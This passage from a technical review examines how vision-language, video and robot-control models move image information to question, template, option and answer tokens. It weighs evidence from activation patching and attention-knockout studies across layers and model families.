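| Relations, two-object scenes | 67.4 | 25.0 | −2.7 | −42.4 | −38.2 |

When the question tokens cannot attend to the image, recognition falls from 100% to 24.5%, the level without any image. Patching showed that LLaVA-1.5, like the other two models, does not take the object's identity from the question tokens. If those tokens were only a fallback, blocking their access to the image should not have lowered recognition while the direct route was open.

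One explanation is that the knockout disrupts the model. Fan and colleagues found that blocking the image in the lowest layers of this model does harm even when the model loses no content it needs, because heads use the image tokens to absorb spare attention. Kim and colleagues cut off every question token from the image in the same model by substituting an average image, and the answer kept nearly all of its score. They also used different pictures, a different question and a different choice of heads, so the comparison is loose, but the results differ in the direction we would expect if the knockout were disruptive.

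The other explanation is that patching traces only what differs between the two pictures, so it misses information they share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that distinguish the two leaders but misses those that represent only that the answer is a country. A red square and a red circle, each at the top of a white background, differ only in shape. If the question tokens carry the information that there is one object and where it is, the model may need this at the last position to identify the shape. Swapping these tokens' activations between the two pictures would change nothing, but cutting the tokens off from the image could still ruin the answer.

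Separating the two explanations would require repeating the LLaVA knockout with average images. Until then, the finding that Qwen3-VL uses the text-mediated route as a backup for recognition cannot be extended to LLaVA, the model on which much of the earlier dispute is based.

### Other weaknesses of the patching tests

When image tokens and question tokens disagree, the answer shows which source has more influence. In normal use they agree, and the weaker source may still contribute. Suppose the image gives "square" a lead of 10 logits over "circle", and patching the question tokens cuts the lead to 4. That drop is 30% of the full swing from +10 to −10. But with two possible answers, the probability of "circle" rises only from 0.00005 to 0.018, so the probability-based restoration score is below 0.02 and all the answers still follow the image. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence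 of no contribution than it looks. Computing the same scores from logits would show whether the question tokens contribute.

The choice of pairs also affects the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of removing each one, then by the effect of restoring it. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly for prompts that differed by a single word (a correlation of 0.996), but poorly for prompts that differed more, with correlations as low as 0.10. The shape pictures differ in one feature, so they are safe by this standard, but the natural recognition pairs use different photographs and share only the question.

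Noise pictures take the model far from anything it normally processes. Salazar and colleagues warn that a corrupted picture may make the model use mechanisms it otherwise wouldn't. So although the test is good evidence that the question tokens hold enough information to answer, it can't show that the model normally gets its answer from them.

The scoring can also hide the effect of a knockout. For prompts without listed options, accuracy counts only the valid answers, so in the shape localisation task the model only has to rank the right word above three others. In the noise test it was scored as correct for all 400 shapes, although its top word was "center" in 399 cases and the restoration score was only 0.08. Even in normal runs, the top word was "center" for 184 pictures and never "top" or "bottom". A knockout that changed the top word from "left" to "center" would therefore count as no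 loss if "left" still ranked above the other three valid answers, so the zeros in the knockout results for this task are weaker evidence than they seem. When the prompt listed the options, the model could choose any word and still got every shape right in the noise test, so the question tokens do hold the position.

### What the earlier views keep and lose

Patching and knockouts both support the text-mediated view for relations. Question tokens also usually hold enough information to answer the question, even when the model relies on something else. However, finding that blocking the direct route does little doesn't show that the model does not use it. The two steps of the text-mediated route also don't necessarily form a chain. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducks. Each step depends on the one before, but he would also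 have survived if there had been no boulder.

Patching supports the direct view's claim that object identity stays in the image tokens until late and does not normally pass through the question. But the view's knockout evidence does not generalize to every model, since Qwen3-VL answered the same kind of question just as well with the direct route closed. The template tokens could also explain the view's best result, the patching of recognition, equally well. Kim and colleagues' own test has a similar limit, because it shows that a small set of heads and positions is enough to produce most of the answer's score, but not that the model uses them.

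Kaduri and colleagues' claim that the prompt holds image content is still well supported, and that content is evidently richer than a rough summary when the question names its subject. But their score of zero after cutting off the prompt shows only that the model needed the prompt. Salazar and colleagues tested only the word that decides the answer, so their results provide little evidence about how a model finds details while writing a description.

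### Tests that would identify a route

Salazar and colleagues recommend combining paired patching to test whether the model uses a route, knockouts to test whether the route is necessary, and corrupted patching to test whether it is sufficient. This is a sound approach, but all three methods need to cover the template tokens. The patching also needs to be finer, because they overwrote whole hidden states, which can affect every later position. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, in which a replaced state affects only one chosen downstream component.

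In the kitchen photograph example, this means the colon reads the image tokens of a blue cup while "cup" and "ASSISTANT" read those of the red one. This blocks no attention edges, so the model has no missing input to compensate for. If the answer changes to "Blue", the model is using what the colon reads directly from the image. Osaka and colleagues used a similar method when they swapped stored image states partway through a reply.

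The question tokens, the template tokens and the last position can each be given either of two pictures, which makes eight combinations. Running all eight would show whether one of these sites determines the answer or several do so together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) likewise recommends running the joint interventions that single patches leave out, because tests at one site cannot in general show how two sites interact. Replacing the picture with an average one at each site in turn, and then at several at once, would show which routes the model can fall back on. Computing time is no great obstacle, since Salazar and colleagues' experiments on all three model families took the equivalent of a few days on a single graphics processor.

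## How the layers and receiving tokens differ between models and tasks

Many of the studies described so far place the transfer of image content in the "early to middle" layers, and many of them tested LLaVA models. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* applied the same knockout to two model families and found that the transfer occurred in those layers in only one of them.

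### The same knockout in LLaVA and InternVL

The study tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and InternVL3.5 8B on two tasks. In the localisation task, the model gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. Intersection over union is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The localisation score is the average success rate at intersection-over-union thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the classification task, the model listed all the objects in the picture. The researchers also painted each object out of its photograph and kept only the objects that the models could then no longer detect, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. Without blocking, the three models scored 35.3, 47.0 and 72.6% on localisation and 58.1, 65.3 and 83.3% on classification.

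The researchers blocked attention from all positions after the image to the object's image tokens, in four neighbouring layers at a time. Performance fell most when they blocked early to middle layers in the LLaVA models and middle to late layers in InternVL.

To locate the difference more precisely, the researchers patched individual attention heads. For 50 images, they copied the output of one head at a time from a run on the original photograph into a run on the version without the object, then measured how much of the perplexity gap between the two runs each head closed. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct answer more probability. The heads that closed the gap most were mainly in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and 16–22 in InternVL.

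Layer numbers are hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 16 is halfway through the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, 44% of the way through InternVL3.5 8B's 36, and only 20% of the way through a model with 80. As a fraction of depth, the effective heads lie at 34–50% in LLaVA-1.5 7B and at 44–61% in InternVL. The heads in InternVL are still later, but the ranges overlap. Fractions are also only a rough guide, since a deeper network need not spread every processing step over proportionally more layers.

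The experiment cannot show why the transfer happens in later layers in InternVL, because the two families use different language models and InternVL3.5 also merges neighbouring patches and processes a thumbnail of the whole picture alongside up to six detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens with an average token lowered InternVL's localisation score by 36.4 points when done in the thumbnail, but by only 9.7 points when done in the tiles.

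The model families also seem to use different content. Shuffling the tokens within an object left LLaVA-1.5 7B's localisation score at 35.3% but lowered InternVL's from 72.6% to 37.7%. The study's conclusion that an object's tokens act as a container whose internal arrangement matters little therefore fits the LLaVA models much better than InternVL.

The layers where information is easiest to decode can differ from the layers where it is transferred. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each image token's place in the picture from its hidden state. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, accuracy peaked around layer 12, among the layers where the knockout hurt localisation. In InternVL, it peaked around layer 7, long before the layers where the knockout did the most damage.

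Within each model, classification and localisation relied on the same early layers, but localisation also depended on later ones. Disabling the heads most important for classification also damaged localisation, even though the two tasks had few of their top heads in common. The models therefore probably identify an object before they locate it. The knockout covered every position after the image together, so it doesn't show whether the question tokens, the template tokens or the written coordinates received the content.

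### A position stored at the object's name

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to separate the receiving tokens. They asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a COCO photograph and its mirror image. At one layer, they replaced hidden states with those from the mirrored run, either for the image tokens, for all the text tokens, or for only the words naming the objects.

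Replacing the image tokens changed the answer in the early layers, and replacing all the text had a growing effect in the later layers. Replacing the object words affected the answer only in a few middle layers. So the word "dog" apparently holds the dog's location for a few layers, after which other text positions contain the needed information.

Kang and colleagues then isolated the part of the object word's state that represents position. They placed each of $N$ objects in every cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded $\phi_L(o; i,j)$, the state at the word for object $o$ in layer $L$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$. They subtracted the object's average over all cells, $\bar\phi_L(o)$, and averaged the remainders over the objects:

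$$\Delta_L(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi_L(o_n; i,j) - \bar\phi_L(o_n)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the word's information about the object itself, and the result, called a spatial ID, represents only the object's location. The proposed explanation is that an image token contains one part for content and another for position, and that "dog" copies both when it attends to the dog's patch.

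To test whether the models use spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues added the ID for one side of the picture to the object word and subtracted the ID for the other side. This reversed the models' preference between the correct answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases (the median across 11 models). Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%.

The direction of the vector therefore matters, but the intervention is strong. Taken literally, the scaling rule makes each added vector five times as long as the hidden state it modifies, although Kang and colleagues say the state's length stays roughly the same. The high rate for random vectors also suggests that the intervention disrupts the model considerably. The mirror experiment is better evidence of what the model normally does, because it inserts only states that the model produced for a real picture.

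### An attribute fetched from the image tokens

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked the reverse kind of question. They showed five models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The question gives the position, and the answer is an attribute of an object that the question doesn't name.

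Suppose the squares are red, green and blue, so the correct answer is "red". A second picture has other colours, and the question about it asks for the square on the right, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the last position's state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Answer | What the copied state supplies |
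|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | "The square on the right", without its colour |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour |

The informative result is "blue", the colour of the right-hand square in the original picture. The last position must therefore have held only information about which square to choose and retrieved the colour afterwards. The same order appeared in every model, at layers 18–21 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22–25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

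Cui and colleagues tested where the information about order comes from by replacing the image tokens for the left and right squares with tokens from another picture. This kept each colour in place but reversed any information about left and right. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. When they also replaced the tokens for the strips of background around the squares, Qwen2-VL-7B chose the square on the wrong side. This effect held from the input up to about layer 23, so text positions must still have been using the image tokens more than 80% of the way through the network.

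Most of the information about order thus comes from the image encoder, which spreads it over the background. When Cui and colleagues removed this information, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the chance level of 33%. The language model then built its own order at the squares' tokens, which affected the answer in layers 11–20. This resembles the self-repair seen in text models, except that it happens among the image tokens, before information passes to the text tokens.

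Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B handled order differently. In Qwen, exchanging the tokens at the input had no effect, but exchanging their states from layer 1 onward did. The extra encoder features that Qwen adds in its first layers still held the original order and evidently outweighed the altered input. Du and colleagues had found that the same model relies on the input for colour questions. In Pixtral, exchanging the states had an effect only in layers 8–17, so the language model appears to work out the order mostly by itself. Pixtral was also much less accurate, scoring 55% on the squares.

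### Why the two spatial studies are compatible

Kang and colleagues found object positions stored at the object words, whereas Cui and colleagues found that the model reads a colour from the image tokens late in the network. The difference could be due to the questions. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" contains a word for the object whose position the model has to report, so the position can be stored there. Cui and colleagues' question about squares has no word for the colour the model has to find. Salazar and colleagues found a similar contrast using patching: relations pass through the question tokens, but object identity does not.

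The studies also traced different steps, with Cui and colleagues testing where order information originates and Kang and colleagues testing which words receive it. Both findings can hold for the same question, and one experiment by Cui and colleagues supports this. They added the directions that encode order to every image token in COCO photographs, then asked left-or-right and above-or-below questions like those of Kang and colleagues. With the strength of the change fixed in advance, it corrected 32–38% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors in held-out tests, compared with 16–19% for random directions. For Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 22–29%, compared with 0–17%. The result confirms that the image tokens are a source of order information, but it doesn't identify which later tokens pass that information on, because changing the image tokens at the input affects every token that reads them, including the object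 words.

Cui and colleagues did not replace object words, and Kang and colleagues did not ask for attributes. Cui and colleagues also did not patch the template tokens separately, so those tokens could also relay the colour in their task.

### Answer options in videos

Unlike questions about a single picture, some questions about a video depend on the order of events. Studies of video models have mostly used multiple-choice questions, and they found that the tokens of the answer options receive much of the visual information.

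*From Vision to Language* used 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair is a correct caption, and the other is a "foil" that differs in one detail, such as a girl walking on a path instead of a carpet. Equal numbers of pairs tested spatial, causal and temporal relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B received 16 frames of the video and both sentences as options A and B. The researchers then inserted each sentence as the model's reply and counted the model as correct if the caption had a higher probability than the foil:

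$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{caption}} - \log P_{\text{foil}} > 0$$

Each knockout stopped one region of the text from attending to the video. The table gives accuracy in percent for the unblocked and text-only runs, and changes in percentage points for the knockouts.

| Condition | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 67 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
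| Text only, no video | 54 | 62 | 55 | 66 |
| Instruction cannot read video | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A cannot read video | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B cannot read video | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options cannot read video | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Reply cannot read video | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Blocking the instruction and both options together from attending to the video removed roughly 80–90% of the accuracy that the video had added, even though the reply could still attend to every frame. The scoring method may partly explain this, because the reply repeats one of the options word for word and so can take the visual content from the matching words in the prompt. A reply that had to name something not in the prompt might depend more on attending to the video directly.

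The study also plots $\Delta$ layer by layer, by applying the logit lens to each layer of a single run in which the chosen edges were blocked in all layers at once. A preference for the correct caption becomes readable in the late layers, from about layer 22 in spatial and causal pairs. Because the layers were not blocked separately, the curves cannot show in which layers information passes from the video to the options.

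Nouns were consistently among the parts of speech most affected by blocking, perhaps because they name the things in the picture. Verbs depended more on the video for temporal pairs than for other kinds of pairs. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguished the caption from the foil, while Qwen2.5-VL depended on the video at more of the words in the options.

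The temporal results are the least reliable. With the video available, the models preferred the correct caption in 43% and 44% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to answer "A" or "B" instead, they reached 77% and 73%. The low scores therefore come largely from comparing sentence probabilities, which also depend on how natural each wording is. For example, accuracy on pairs with "while" was 13% for Qwen and 17% for LLaVA. A knockout measured against that baseline is weak evidence of how information on the order of events reaches the text.

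*Map the Flow* is more informative about temporal questions and about depth, because it slid a nine-layer window through the network. Its main model was a 32-layer LLaVA-NeXT that the researchers had trained further on videos, and they repeated the tests on three other models. Image tokens from different frames first exchanged information in the early to middle layers. Among questions the model had answered correctly, blocking that exchange in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 18% on questions about scene changes and by 61% on counting moving objects. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that temporal reasoning emerges from interactions among visual tokens.

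Video content then reached the question, and content from the question reached the last position somewhat later. Most of what reached the last position came from the correct option. For questions about actions and scenes, video content mostly reached that option directly. For questions about an object's direction of movement or a count, it went first to the rest of the question, which names the object, and then to the option.

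The researchers also tested whether these connections were enough on their own. In the main model, they kept cross-frame attention (e.g. in layers 6–15), the question's access to the video (e.g. in layers 6–20), and the last position's access to the question (e.g. in layers 16–25). They blocked the last position's access to the video in every layer. With 42% of the attention edges left, accuracy on the TVBench benchmark was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they removed the same number of edges at random. On TOMATO, a second benchmark, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.2%. The text-mediated route was therefore sufficient for these multiple-choice questions, although the intact model may also use the direct route.

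The receiving token changed when the researchers replaced the answer options with the beginning of a reply, such as "The gray cube moves to the", and asked for the next word. Visual content then converged at the last position, as it did in Neo and colleagues' object-naming task. The model and videos stayed the same, so the difference must come from the prompt. However, the new prompt both removed the options and supplied part of an answer, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

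In longer replies, verbs the model had already written also received information from the video. The first verb depended more on video information passed through the question, while later verbs depended increasingly on video information passed through earlier words of the reply.

### How few image tokens the text needs

So far the comparison has concerned the reading side. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, varied which image tokens the text could read, and found that the effect depended on the benchmark. They gave each image token $v_i$ in LLaVA-1.5 7B a score based on the strongest attention it received from any text token in each of the $L$ layers:

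$$\mu_{v_i} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \max_j a_{i,j}^{\ell}$$

Here $a_{i,j}^{\ell}$ is the attention from text token $j$ to image token $i$ in layer $\ell$. The experiment then blocked all text tokens from attending to the image tokens with the lowest or highest scores. Image tokens could still attend to one another.

Hiding the lowest-scoring 90% of image tokens hardly changed performance on questions about everyday scenes (RealWorldQA), text in pictures (TextVQA) or counts (CountBench). Hiding the highest-scoring 10% cut the TextVQA score by more than half but had less effect on questions about medium and large objects. This difference is plausible because a written word may cover only a few patches, whereas a large object covers many patches that can substitute for one another. However, hiding the most-attended tokens also redirects the most attention to other positions, and this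 disruption may cause some of the loss.

Blocking image tokens could also improve scores. Liu and colleagues developed a rule that hides image tokens whose attention is spread evenly over the layers instead of peaking in a few. It raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's score on RealWorldQA from 55.6% to 60.5%, but on TextVQA only from 47.8% to 49.9%. Hiding the same share of tokens at random left RealWorldQA at 55.7%, so the gain there came from which tokens were hidden.

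### Robot-control models

Some models use a vision-language network to control a robot, so the last positions produce movements instead of words. *VLA-Trace* compared two of them, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. OpenVLA has the usual design, with the image first and a causal mask. In π0.5, the image and instruction tokens can attend to each other. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks in varied scenes, while the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene and differ only in what the robot must do. The table gives success rates in percent with attention blocked in all layers.

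| Blocked attention | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| Actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between image and text, and actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In π0.5, the action tokens need to attend directly to the image tokens. In the Goal tasks, where the scene does not reveal what to do, they do not need to attend to the text, but success drops sharply if the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction. The instruction must therefore reach the action tokens through the image tokens. This reverses the text-mediated route and requires an architecture in which image tokens can attend to text.

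OpenVLA depends on its text tokens in every task. This is consistent with visual information reaching the actions through the text, but doesn't establish it, because blocking the text also hides the instruction. On a third set of tasks, which tests spatial relations, OpenVLA still succeeded 44% of the time when attention from its actions to the image was blocked, compared with 75.5% normally, so the text positions must have held a good deal of visual information.

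The last row also suggests that lost content doesn't explain every collapse. When image and text tokens could not attend to each other, π0.5 failed all the LIBERO-10 tasks. Blocking the actions from attending to the text as well raised success to 71.5%, even though it left the model with less information. Text states computed without access to the image seem to have interfered with the model's actions. Structural tokens may matter too. Averaged over four sets of tasks, hiding only the instruction from π0.5's actions lowered success by 1.3 points, but hiding all the text (the instruction plus a start marker and a line break) lowered it by about 14.

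*VLA-Trace* also blocked attention layer by layer. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 depended on the image in a narrow range of layers, and blocking the most sensitive layer reduced success to 4%. OpenVLA had wider sensitive ranges, where blocking the text reduced success to zero. Two models for the same job can therefore differ both in which positions receive information and in how widely the transfer spreads across layers.

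### The studies compared

The table below compares these results with those from earlier sections. Percentages are layer numbers divided by the model's number of layers. They are approximate because some studies blocked wide windows of layers and others located individual heads.

Even within LLaVA-1.5 7B, the sensitive range depends on the task and the blocked edges. It is about 34–50% of the depth for the heads that help to locate or identify an object, and 47–75% for attention from the last position to an object the model has to name. The model family doesn't fix the depth either, since InternVL's range is relatively late in the localisation study but not when the model describes a picture. In several models, question tokens take in content in roughly the early to middle layers, while the last position tends to do so later.

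| Study | Model and task | Edges blocked | Critical layers | Receiving tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B, six types of GQA question | Question to image | 0–4 and around 10 (0–10% and 25%) | Question tokens, especially the correct option |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming an object | Last position to object and surroundings | 15–24 (47–75%) | Last position |
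| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B, describing a picture | All text to image outside a band | 20–40 sufficient (25–50%) | Prompt text and generated words |
| Osaka and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, counting without reasoning | Question to image | Up to about 44 for shapes (69%) and 24 for photographs (38%) | Question tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming the main object | Single text positions to image, by mean ablation | Middle and later | Role words of the template and last position |
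| *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5 7B, locating and listing objects | All later positions to object | Early to middle; key heads at 11–16 (34–50%) | Not separated |
| The same study | InternVL3.5 8B, same tasks | Same | Middle to late; key heads at 16–22 (44–61%) | Not separated |
| Kang and colleagues | Several models, left or right | None; patched states | Narrow middle band | Object words |
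| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, colour of a neighbouring square | None; patched states | 20–23 (71–82%) | Last position |
| *From Vision to Language* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, choosing a caption | Regions of text to video | Not separated; all blocked together | Answer options |
| *Map the Flow* | LLaVA-NeXT 7B trained on video, multiple choice | Question to video; last position to question | About 6–20 (19–63%); about 16–25 (50–78%) | Correct option; last position if there are no options |
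| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B, scenes, written text and counting | All text to selected image tokens | Not separated | Not separated |
| *VLA-Trace* | π0.5, robot control | Actions to image or text | One narrow range | Action positions, from the image |
| The same study | OpenVLA, robot control | Actions to image or text | Several wider ranges | Action positions, from both text and image |
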